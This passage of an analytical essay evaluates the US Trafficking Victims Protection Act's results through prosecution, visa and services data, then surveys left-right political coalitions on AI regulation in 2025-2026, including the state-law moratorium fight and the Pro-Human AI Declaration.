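Smith is the most prominent veteran of the 2000 campaign still working on the law. He has treated the administration as an ally and sought its help. In his *Report on Human Trafficking Issues to the 2026 Annual Session* (2026), written for an assembly of European and North American legislators, he describes asking Attorney General Pam Bondi and one of her deputies to support his bill. Catholic sisters have pressed Congress more openly. One of their organizations, the National Advocacy Center of the Sisters of the Good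 Shepherd, co-hosted a briefing at the Capitol on July 14, 2026, according to *Catholic anti-trafficking advocates urge Congress to pass stalled trafficking bill*. Neither Equality Now nor the National Association of Evangelicals was a host, though that doesn't show they were indifferent. The loudest criticism has come from Democrats such as Blumenthal and from ATEST, which formed long after the law passed.

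### Whether renewal brought abortion back

The need to renew the law does not by itself explain why abortion divided the allies. They renewed it three times before abortion became an obstacle, and the 2015 fight was over a new fund. The 2011 and 2015 disputes both began with a decision about money for victims' health care. The department would have had to make that decision in 2011 even under a permanent law, because the bishops' contract was ending.

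The lack of conflict before 2011 was also partly due to who was in power. Bush's officials accepted the bishops' terms, so abortion opponents had nothing to complain about. Supporters of abortion rights could fairly say that the truce had ended in 2006, when the government hired a contractor that refused to pay for abortions. Obama's officials reversed the policy, and under Trump the government has moved to restrict grants to groups that focus on undocumented migrants or LGBTQ people. The allies of 2000 had agreed on what Congress would enact, but each new administration could use the grants to reopen disputes they had not resolved.

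Smith could not make the department hire the bishops, but because the law had to be renewed, he could delay a bill the department needed. Without an expiry date, he would have needed a majority for a conscience clause, which he never had. In less contentious years, the expiry dates had helped keep the coalition together.

The lapse since 2021 shows that keeping abortion out of a renewal bill isn't enough to pass it either. Smith's current bill has no conscience clause, and no member of the House committee opposed it, yet it has gone more than a year without a vote. The 2011 renewal stalled because some members cared intensely about one clause, but the likelier problem now is that too few members care enough about the bill to demand a vote.

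## Judging the law's results

Smith and his allies ask Congress to renew the TVPA because they think it works. Whether it works depends partly on what each coalition partner wanted from it in 2000.

- **Conservative Christians** wanted long prison terms for traffickers, pressure on foreign governments and a smaller sex trade.
- **Abolitionist feminists** wanted prosecutors to go after pimps and buyers whatever the woman had agreed to, and wanted help for women leaving prostitution.
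- **Liberal Democrats and the pragmatists** wanted officials to find victims of every kind of trafficking, including forced labor, and to give them legal status and services.
- **The Clinton administration** wanted other governments to pass their own laws and cooperate with American investigators.

Sex-worker-rights feminists, who were outside the coalition, would also count the harm that sex workers reported after FOSTA. Everyone wanted fewer victims, but nobody can measure whether the number has fallen.

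### The estimates behind the campaign

In 2000 both parties relied on the estimate that traffickers brought about 50,000 women and children into the United States every year. The text that the House Judiciary Committee approved that April lists the estimate as a finding, along with a worldwide total of "millions".

Five years later, officials had cut their estimate of the number of people trafficked into the United States by about two-thirds. *Scope of the Problem*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's report on fiscal years 2001 to 2005, gives a maximum of 17,500 victims a year. The lower figure was a new estimate of a hidden trade, so it does not show that trafficking had fallen.

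Even the lower figure was hard to reconcile with the number of victims the police were finding. Since 2001 federal, state and local law enforcement had helped fewer than 1,000 victims, little more than 1 percent of the total if 17,500 people had arrived each year. The department offered several explanations. The estimates might mix trafficking with smuggling or with migrant prostitution. Victims hide because they fear both their captors and the police. Local officers might also have freed people without telling Washington, or without recognizing them as trafficking victims. McGaha and Evans, in *Where Are the Victims?*, call the difference a "credibility gap".

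In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the estimate that traffickers moved 600,000 to 800,000 people across borders worldwide each year. GAO's *Human Trafficking* (2006) reported that one person had produced the estimate and had not documented all of his work, so others might not be able to reproduce it. The agency responsible for the estimate broadly accepted this description. In 2002 the State Department had given a range of 700,000 to 4 million, according to *Human Trafficking* on the research website Scorecard Diplomacy.

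The government still has no reliable figure for the extent of trafficking in the United States. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Human Trafficking Data Collection Activities, 2025* (2026) states that the bureau's current surveys cannot produce a national estimate. The national hotline identified 13,623 possible trafficking situations in fiscal year 2025, but the police have not verified these reports.

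The high estimates of trafficking helped the campaign but later made the law look worse. A few hundred rescues looked like failure next to an estimated 50,000 arrivals a year, although officials might have been reaching a much larger share of the real victims. Nobody can tell from these data whether trafficking has risen or fallen since 2000.

### Prosecutions and convictions

Prosecutions are easier to count. Prosecutors filed 18 cases in the five fiscal years before the law and 91 in the five after it, according to the Department of Justice's *Halting Human Trafficking with a Record Number of Successful Investigations and Prosecutions*. The table adds figures for two later years from the State Department's *2011 Trafficking in Persons Report* and the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Justice Data* (2026).

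| Fiscal years | Sex trafficking cases | Labor trafficking cases | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1996–2000** (five years) | 7 | 11 | 61% |
| **2001–2005** (five years) | 68 | 23 | 25% |
| **2010** | 71 | 32 | 31% |
| **2024** | 136 | 10 | 7% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The 2010 figures, for instance, leave out child prostitution cases that prosecutors brought under other laws. For 2024, the Congressional Research Service presents its split between sex and labor trafficking as a breakdown of the 223 people charged, but the two figures add up to 146, the number of cases.

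The Justice Department advertised an 871 percent rise in sex trafficking cases, but the starting number was only seven. The increase was still real, and convictions in those cases rose from 20 to 109. In fiscal year 2010, federal prosecutors won 141 convictions for sex and labor trafficking together, and the average prison sentence was 11.8 years. Conservative Christians and abolitionists had both wanted sentences that long.

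Progress since then has been uneven. The State Department's *2020 Trafficking in Persons Report* noted that prosecutions had fallen for the second year in a row. *Inside the 2025 TIP Report*, a summary by the anti-trafficking group PACT, reported that convictions reached 289 in fiscal year 2023 and fell to 210 the next year, almost entirely because there were fewer for sex trafficking.

The law deserves credit for some of these cases. In one, a man and his girlfriend ran an internet prostitution business from their home, at times selling girls as young as 14. He beat women who disobeyed him and supplied drugs to some who were addicted. He was sentenced to more than 14 years in prison. The Mann Act generally requires travel across a state line, but the TVPA does not, so the department thinks cases like this might previously have gone unprosecuted.

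In other cases the older law was enough to convict. Three defendants in Florida were convicted in 2001 of using beatings, threats, and debts for food and cocaine to hold homeless men in an orange-picking crew. The crime predated the TVPA, so prosecutors could not use the new offense.

Officials also changed their priorities. In early 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft put the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division in charge of trafficking, and in 2004 the FBI began its own initiative. Both steps were possible under the old statutes, but they would have been less likely without the new law and the groups that had campaigned for it. Because the law and the new priorities arrived at almost the same time, their separate effects can't be determined from the case counts.

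The Bureau of Justice Statistics publishes much larger yearly totals:

| Fiscal year | People prosecuted | People convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,030 | 616 |
| 2014 | 1,051 | 725 |
| 2015 | 1,049 | 769 |
| 2016 | 1,093 | 771 |
| 2017 | 1,163 | 790 |
| 2018 | 1,107 | 777 |
| 2019 | 1,235 | 837 |
| 2020 | 1,343 | 658 |
| 2021 | 1,672 | 809 |
| 2022 | 1,656 | 1,118 |
| 2023 | 1,782 | 1,008 |

The totals are larger because the bureau counts other crimes as trafficking, including the sexual exploitation of children and taking people across state lines for illegal sex. Only 183 of the 1,160 defendants in its 2023 breakdown faced charges of forced labor, sex trafficking, slavery or peonage, the group of crimes that the TVPA expanded. Most of the growth in this table is therefore weak evidence of the law's effects.

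About 94 percent of those 183 defendants were US citizens. The campaigners of 1999 had talked mostly about international gangs and foreign women, but prosecutors have used the law largely against Americans.

Most police officers and prosecutors work for states and cities, and every state now has its own trafficking law. The federal law encouraged states to pass these laws, but state legislators decided how far to go. Many legislatures copied the Justice Department's model. State and local police reported 3,702 trafficking incidents in 2024 and arrested 790 people, according to the Congressional Research Service.

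Some states went further than Congress. *The Elastic Meaning(s) of Human Trafficking*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes a Massachusetts trafficking law that does not require force, fraud or coercion, a definition abolitionists had failed to get from Congress. The law makes almost anyone who sells sex a potential victim. Under it, undocumented people have gained immigration protection, and others have been able to clear certain criminal records. The article also warns that defining trafficking so broadly could weaken the term.

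### Visas for victims

The TVPA created the T visa, so every one issued can be credited to the law, but far fewer people have received one than Congress allowed. According to USCIS's *Number of Form I-914, Application for T Nonimmigrant Status*, the agency approved T visas for 247 victims in fiscal year 2008. It approved 7,820 from 2008 through 2020, when the yearly limit of 5,000 would have allowed 65,000.

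| Fiscal year | Victims applying | Victims approved | Median wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 908 | 619 | 5.9 |
| 2019 | 1,242 | 500 | 16.2 |
| 2023 | 8,598 | 2,181 | 12.3 |
| 2024 | 15,332 | 3,786 | 14.9 |
| 2025 | 37,177 | 1,398 | 20.8 |

The waiting times and recent application figures come from *Processing of the T Visa* (2026), a report based on government data by the Coalition to Abolish Slavery and Trafficking (Cast), a large provider of services to survivors. Cast also found that approvals fell from about 77 percent of decided cases in 2023 to about 37 percent in 2025. In the last three months of 2025, officials approved 157 applicants and refused 178.

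By October 2026, the government's posted processing time was three years, according to Border Crossing Law's *I-914 Processing Time (Application for T Nonimmigrant Status)* (2026), meaning that officials had decided eight in ten of their recent cases within that time. People still waiting may wait much longer. An application alone does not protect anyone from deportation. Applicants can get temporary protection and a work permit if officials find their claim genuine on a first look, but in the last quarter of 2025 the agency received 9,150 requests for these permits and approved 124.

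Cast's *T Visa Applications* attributes the jump in applications to growing awareness of the visa. Lamar Smith's warning in 2000 that the visa could become "a general amnesty" could also be partly right, since the chance of a work permit and protection from deportation might attract weak claims as well as genuine ones. The higher refusal rate doesn't settle the matter, because a new administration was deciding the cases and may have applied the rules more strictly. Nobody will know how strong the newer applications are until officials have decided most of them.

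The limit of 5,000 never restricted anyone in the years shown here, despite the argument over it in Congress. It soon could, because the agency had 59,187 undecided applications at the end of 2025. If it approved only half of them, the visas would use up the limit for almost six years.

### Services to victims

The law's grants have reached more people than its visas. In fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, 288 organizations with Justice Department grants took on 13,631 new clients. The health department's grantees provided case management to 1,500 foreign victims and 782 Americans or permanent residents. Some people may appear in both counts.

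The programs started small and mostly served foreigners. A Justice Department pilot for American minors helped 45 young people in the first half of 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Trafficking in Persons* (2010) still listed equal treatment of citizens and foreigners, and of sex and labor trafficking victims, as an open issue.

Client numbers include people who show strong signs of trafficking but whom nobody has confirmed as victims. This can make the numbers much larger. In 2010, according to the Department of Justice, federally funded police task forces recorded 896 potential victims. They had confirmed 188, ruled out 118 and not yet classified the other 590.

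The grants are a direct result of the law, but the totals don't measure whether clients found safe housing, stayed out of debt or escaped their traffickers for good. ATEST notes that the 2025 TIP Report itself called support for victims "inadequate". Since then the administration has left much of the grant money unspent, so victims can probably get less help now than the 2024 figures suggest.

### What the TIP Report changed abroad

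The yearly report on other governments has the best evidence of any part of the law. Kelley and Simmons (2015) argue in *Politics by number* that ratings work as social pressure. Officials care how their country compares with others, and a simple grade makes the comparison easy for journalists, campaigners and rival governments to use.

Kelley and Simmons studied when countries made trafficking a crime. In its early years the State Department did not rate every country, so some governments escaped its scrutiny. They found that countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking when the department included them in its trafficking report. Countries on its watch list, a group just above the lowest tier, were also more likely to do so.

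The department did not choose at random which governments to rate and warn, and it may have chosen those already under pressure from local campaigners. The UN protocol of 2000 also required its members to criminalize trafficking, so many governments would have passed laws anyway. Kelley and Simmons's finding is still more informative than a count of new laws, because it links the change to the American ratings. It is reasonable to give the TVPA some credit for the timing and number of those laws.

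Critics also object that a government can pass a law to please Washington and then prosecute almost nobody. Kelley and Simmons's result concerns only whether governments passed laws, so it doesn't answer this objection. In 2014 the State Department reported that governments and others had identified 44,000 victims worldwide in the past year, and suggested that the true number might be 20 million. The gap is probably due partly to very weak enforcement and partly to an estimate that was much too high. But prosecutors need a statute before they can bring any case, so even a law that a government passed cynically may become useful when a more willing government takes office.

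The other objection is that diplomacy influences the ratings. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Reforming the Trafficking in Persons Report* supports the report but calls its history "muddled", citing Malaysia and Cuba. The State Department moved both out of the lowest tier in 2015, while the United States was negotiating a trade agreement that included Malaysia and restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba. GAO had already found in 2006 that the department's process for settling internal disagreements over ratings lacked credibility, and that the department often failed to explain why countries deserved the top tier.

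Kelley and Simmons's finding can still hold if the ratings are political, because governments can respond to a bad grade even if they consider it unfair. But favoritism weakens the pressure on favored countries, and if enough governments expect it, they will try to improve their relations with Washington instead of their police work.

GAO also found that the U.S. government had never evaluated whether its anti-trafficking programs abroad worked. The government had spent about $375 million on them since 2001, including some money for projects only partly about trafficking. The TIP Report was supposed to guide this spending, but agencies did not consistently match their projects to the failings it described.

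### Whether the sex trade crowded out forced labor

Human rights and labor groups warned in 2007 that prostitution cases would take police time away from forced labor. Federal figures seem to support them. Labor cases fell from 61 percent of federal trafficking cases before the law to 7 percent in 2024. Forced labor made up about 21 percent of the trafficking incidents that state and local police reported that year, a larger share than in the cases federal prosecutors brought.

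But a smaller share does not always mean fewer cases. Prosecutors filed 11 labor cases in the five years before the law, 23 in the next five, and 32 in 2010 alone. Labor cases grew alongside sex cases over that decade. The drop to 10 in 2024 is better evidence for the critics, though it is only one year. The State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2024) described a significant rise in labor trafficking convictions the year before.

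Forced labor can also be harder to find. A brothel has to attract customers, which gives the police a way to find it, while a farm or a private household can keep its workers out of sight. Foreign workers have strong reasons to avoid the authorities, especially if their employer has threatened to report them. These difficulties would produce a low share of labor cases even if prosecutors cared equally about both crimes. But the difficulties existed before 2000, so they can't explain why the share has fallen so much.

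Defenders of the coalition can reply that there would have been no law for labor victims to use without the campaign against the sex trade. The history of the bill largely supports this. Congress took twelve years to respond to the Supreme Court's *Kozminski* ruling, and the bills against every kind of trafficking had not passed by the time Smith widened his own bill. Armey had promised a vote to people campaigning against the sex trade.

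Something similar may have happened at the UN. *The Elastic Meaning(s) of Human Trafficking* quotes the legal scholar Anne Gallagher, who thinks governments would have been much less enthusiastic about the protocol if they had understood how far it would reach into their factories, farms, fishing boats and private homes.

The coalition's leaders don't deserve all the credit, however, since Horowitz and, at first, Smith wanted to leave forced labor out of the bill. If Democrats, the administration and the pragmatists had accepted the narrower version, provisions against forced labor might have taken many more years to pass.

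Labor victims are probably better off than they would have been without the campaign, though they have received less attention than the law's text would suggest. The new forced labor crime let prosecutors bring cases based on threats and schemes instead of violence. In an early case, four defendants had recruited young Mexican migrants for farm work in New York with false promises of good wages, then kept them in the fields by threatening to turn them over to the Border Patrol. The defendants argued that the TVPA was too vague and that Congress had no power to pass it. The court rejected both arguments, which made it easier to use the law against other farm employers.

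Workers have also used the law without waiting for prosecutors, by suing their traffickers. Congress gave victims that right in 2003, after dropping it from the original act. Phelps (2026), in *Using Civil Litigation to Combat Human Trafficking*, tracks these suits in the federal courts and sorts the forced labor cases by sector. Lawsuits may help labor victims more than victims of the sex trade, since an employer often has money to pay damages and a pimp may not.

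## Left–right alliances on AI in 2025 and 2026

American conservatives and progressives began working together on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025, at first mostly to block proposals they opposed. Opposing a bill is fairly easy for such an alliance, because the partners only have to agree that it should fail. A joint statement requires them to agree on wording, but it binds nobody. Drafting a law is much harder, because they have to settle who must do what and who will enforce it. So far these alliances have won one important vote and signed several statements, but they have not passed a comprehensive law.

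### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax breaks and spending cuts that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Overriding state laws with a federal law or order is called preemption. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican on the party's far right, voted for the bill and later wrote that she would have voted no if she had known about the ban.

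Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. The Senate's version used funding to pressure states instead of banning their laws outright. According to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, $42 billion in broadband funding was at stake for states that kept enforcing their AI laws.

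Nobody ran the opposition as a single campaign. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists Senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders on the left, union leaders, very religious conservatives, Greene, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and host of the *War Room* podcast. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the liberal Center for American Progress also objected. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

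Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so the Democrats could not remove the ban alone. The result depended largely on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. On the last weekend of June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main supporter, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws protecting children and performers. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes what happened next. The night of the deal, LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis warning that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. By Monday evening she had left the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision.

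On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin overstates the opposition to the ban, because Cruz himself voted to delete it once he had lost. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes him blaming China, California's Democratic governor and "radical left-wing groups", without mentioning the Republican governors.

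Transformer called the vote more a victory for opponents of the technology companies than for AI safety, by which it meant efforts to prevent extreme harm from advanced systems. Its editor was willing to bet that a ban covering only state laws against extreme risks would have passed. Blackburn's behavior supports this. She accepted a ban when she thought it would not harm children and musicians, and changed her mind when she learned that it might. But LawAI and other AI safety groups supplied the analysis and did much of the organizing, so the child safety groups might well have lost without them.

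The ban's supporters kept trying, and in December 2025 Trump moved against state AI laws by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt since then, so the dispute was continuing at the end of November 2026.

### The evangelical letter to Trump

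In May 2025, while the House was considering the ban, the evangelical ministers Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore sent Trump an open letter. Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, shared the letter with journalists. Woolf appears to describe the same letter but mentions a larger group of ministers.

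Moore and Rodriguez wanted AI that cures diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also warned against a world without work. Their one concrete request was for Trump to consider convening a council on the ethics of AI. They did not ask him to slow down. They wrote of the race with other countries, "There is no alternative. We must win", though not "at any cost".

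The request was mild enough to sign easily, but also to ignore. Trump does not appear to have convened the council. In *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, a September 2026 report for the Christian broadcaster CBN, Aaron (2026) described him as "doubling down" on his opposition to slowing AI development. The letter probably mattered more for the relationships behind it, since Moore later signed a much more demanding document from the same institute.

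### The statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. CyberScoop reported that the organizers' reasons included unemployment, loss of human control and dignity, national security and possible extinction.

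The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. They also included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signers the broadest group ever to endorse an open letter on AI safety.

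The statement succeeded in drawing broad support, but the ban has not happened. Companies kept building stronger models, as they had in 2023 after the institute asked for a six-month pause. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) made that comparison on the day of the launch. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or the public has consented, and signers did not have to consider who would. Bannon and Rice could both endorse a ban without discussing which government agency would have the power to impose it.

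### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

For its next, more ambitious project, the institute brought together about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. Nobody knew who else was coming until they entered the room. The main account by an outside reporter is Nguyen's article for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). It places the meeting in early January, while the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives the dates as January 26 to 28. The participants could not reveal who had attended or what anyone had said, but several agreed to speak about their own part.

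Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute, had invited church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers, after testing the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. The institute deliberately excluded the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that the companies' views always dominated other AI conferences. The institute had included the industry in 2017, when the future heads of the leading AI companies helped endorse an earlier set of principles.

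The participants agreed faster than they expected, and at least 94 percent of them approved each principle. Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who attended, compared the subject to poison in the water supply, which people of any party would oppose. The high approval is less surprising because the institute had chosen the guests and had drafted the text with some of them in earlier workshops.

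The institute published the declaration on March 4. Its 33 principles go well beyond the October statement:

- **Control:** Powerful systems must have an off switch. Nobody should design AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human direction or resist shutdown.
- **Power:** AI companies should get no monopolies, bailouts or exemptions from oversight.
- **Children and families:** Companies must test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and must not exploit children's emotional attachment.
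- **Liberty:** The law must not treat AI systems as persons, and AI must not curtail speech or religious practice.
- **Accountability:** Developers should be liable for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties for certain harms.

The declaration also repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence, with one small change. The October statement required a consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, but the declaration requires only a consensus that it *can* be. A scientist who believes safe development is possible, but doesn't trust the companies to manage it, would still support the ban under the October wording but might have to accept lifting it under the declaration's.

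*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin 2026), the institute's press release, names the first supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Bannon, Rice, Ralph Nader and Moore. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, which belonged to the Initiative Against Sexual Trafficking in 2000, also signed.

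By December 2026, the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 individuals and 313 organizations. The individuals include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, so the industry is no longer entirely absent.

Signing commits people to less than the list of names suggests. The print version states that signers "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble carries only the institute's name. The Verge corrected its article because the institute had listed the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, as a signer. The actual signer was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, which published its own statement alongside. That statement also supports "the spirit" of the principles, but it rejects the idea that the adoption of AI is inevitable and adds demands that the other signers did not have to accept, including stronger rights to bargain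 collectively.

The institute paid for a poll of 1,004 likely voters to show that the public agreed. Eighty percent preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The question contrasted an attractive phrase with an unattractive one and mentioned no tradeoffs, so the result is weak evidence of what voters would accept in a law. The poll also found that 69 percent wanted superintelligence banned until proven safe, which is closer to a real policy.

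The declaration has led to a campaign but not yet to a law. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, it cannot endorse candidates. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, helped draft the text although she missed the New Orleans meeting. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but that lawmakers might get nervous if it allied with churches and political opponents.

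### What the partners want

| Partners | Main aims | What they fear or object to |
|---|---|---|
| **Parents and child-safety groups** | Limits on chatbots for minors | Sexual grooming and encouragement of suicide |
| **Unions and performers** | Jobs, bargaining rights, control of their voices and likenesses | Employers replacing workers or copying artists |
| **Religious conservatives** | Protection of family, faith and human dignity | Machines that take the place of people, or of God |
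| **State officials** | Power to pass and enforce their own laws | A federal ban with nothing to replace state protections |
| **Populists of left and right** | Curbs on large technology companies | A few billionaires controlling the economy |
| **AI safety groups** | Control of advanced systems | Loss of human control, and extinction |

Most of the partners share several of these aims. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted light regulation and "guardrails" for children. She opposed the federal ban as a legislator whose work it would undo and as a grandmother. Markey, a progressive Democrat from Massachusetts, gave similar reasons. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes him saying that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires.

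The partners disagree more about extinction than about child safety, and some of the industry's critics think the danger is invented. Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist and critic of the big technology companies, told Woolf that statistical processes applied to stored data could never threaten human existence. He thinks companies talk about extinction to make their products look revolutionary. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks the evangelical objection comes from the belief that God gave humans a special place that nothing else should take. Someone who holds that belief could want superintelligence banned even if engineers proved it safe.

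### Drafting laws together

Members of Congress from both parties have drafted some AI laws together, mostly narrow ones. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets sexual deepfakes published without consent, passed with wide bipartisan support and Melania Trump's endorsement. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a joint draft on general AI regulation. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". The fight of 2025 had united people who wanted to keep state laws, but Obernolte and Trahan had to agree on what federal standard would justify overriding them.

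Activists have mostly supported bills that politicians had already written. In early 2026 Humans First, a new group with organizers from both left and right, lobbied for the Florida AI Bill of Rights, which Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed. Among other things, the bill would require a parent's consent before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot. The state senate passed it, but the speaker of the Florida House refused to hold a vote.

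### Geoffrey Miller's appeal to conservatives

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which drew about 1,200 people, including many who worked for the Trump administration. He went to find allies because he thought most AI safety advocates leaned left and were neglecting the party that controlled the White House and Congress. He posted the text on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of AI, as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

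He argued that superintelligence would ruin five things his audience cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent little time on extinction because many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about it. Instead he described AI tutors teaching children "Bay Area leftist" values and compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate. On religion, he said AI developers were trying to fill "a god-shaped hole in their souls" with faith in a coming machine god. He attributed this faith to millions of "tech bros, AI devs, VCs, Rationalists, and effective accelerationists".

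Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Rationalists, the community that grew up around the forum LessWrong, include many of the people who first warned that AI could kill everyone. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, replied that he had expected to like the post. He could not see how Miller was building a coalition while naming rationalists among the groups trying to destroy religion. He thought anyone the speech persuaded would discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem.

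Miller answered that regulation and treaties were not enough, and that moral stigma against everyone who builds such systems would work best. He thought technical safety work often served as cover for AI companies, and that many rationalists were naive about this. His complaint has some basis, since AI companies do employ many safety researchers, but it doesn't justify what he told the conference. A rationalist who works on safety out of fear of superintelligence is not worshipping it. His remarks about immigrants would also have made the speech useless with progressive partners. Miller said that he got good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media afterward, so he may have won allies on the right while making it harder for other advocates to work with them.

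### Humans First and the trouble with a big tent

Humans First tried to bring the left and the right into one organization. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had incubated it and given it a loan. Alexander McCoy, who had organized events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, directed its liberal coalition. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump who helped organize the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, directed its conservative coalition. Joe Allen joined as a senior fellow.

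In March 2026 the group held a meeting in a Manhattan church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* put the audience at close to 75. Spitfire News, whose reporter attended, noted that all three speakers came from the left, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. In Florida, conservatives had represented the group. So Humans First had one name and one budget but presented itself partly differently to each audience.

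During the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel that called Humans First a trap for conservatives. Schachtel traced Humans First to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and whose wealthy donors have funded much of the work on AI safety. Sacks's post had more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, called the essay "troubling". Allen replied that nobody had recruited him as a stooge and that he had been working on AI for years.

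A month after the meeting, the group dropped its left wing and relaunched under Kremer as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" for an "America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer said the mixed group had been a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because left and right organize differently and use different words. Schachtel's attack may also have played a part. A conservative group with progressive staff was easy to portray as a front. The relaunched group was harder to portray that way, though some Trump allies remained suspicious. Kremer denied taking money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation had funded the Center for AI Safety.

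The new version quickly took up a demand of the AI safety movement. On May 18 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before companies release them. This weakens Transformer's 2025 guess that conservatives would not defend rules against extreme risks, although activists can promise support more easily than senators. The same month, according to Democracy Now!, Trump canceled a signing ceremony for an AI order after several technology executives reportedly warned him against it.

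The partners also disagreed about a law they might have won. Spitfire News pointed out that nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting feared mass surveillance, yet the Florida bill would probably make companies check the ages of all users, which can mean collecting adults' identity documents. Its reporter also asked who would enforce laws that left and right passed together, which for now would be the Trump administration and officials such as DeSantis. She cited FOSTA, the 2018 law against websites that promote prostitution, as a warning about well-meant internet laws.

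Money also strains these alliances. Humans First asked politicians to refuse donations from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has called for stricter rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the progressive Higher Ground Institute, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, a network that supports candidates who favor AI safety. Activists who want AI money out of politics can vote for the same candidates as safety groups that spend it, but the two will have trouble campaigning together.

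### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. He expects a strong law on advanced AI early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than Obernolte and Trahan had proposed. He argues that Democrats have much less need to compromise with majorities of that size.

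Even with 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans, because most bills require 60 votes to get through the Senate. Trump can also veto anything they pass (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), and overriding him would take 67 senators and two-thirds of the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. If that guess about Trump's mood is wrong, conservatives he listens to, such as Bannon and Kremer, could matter more to a Democratic Congress than they did to a Republican one.

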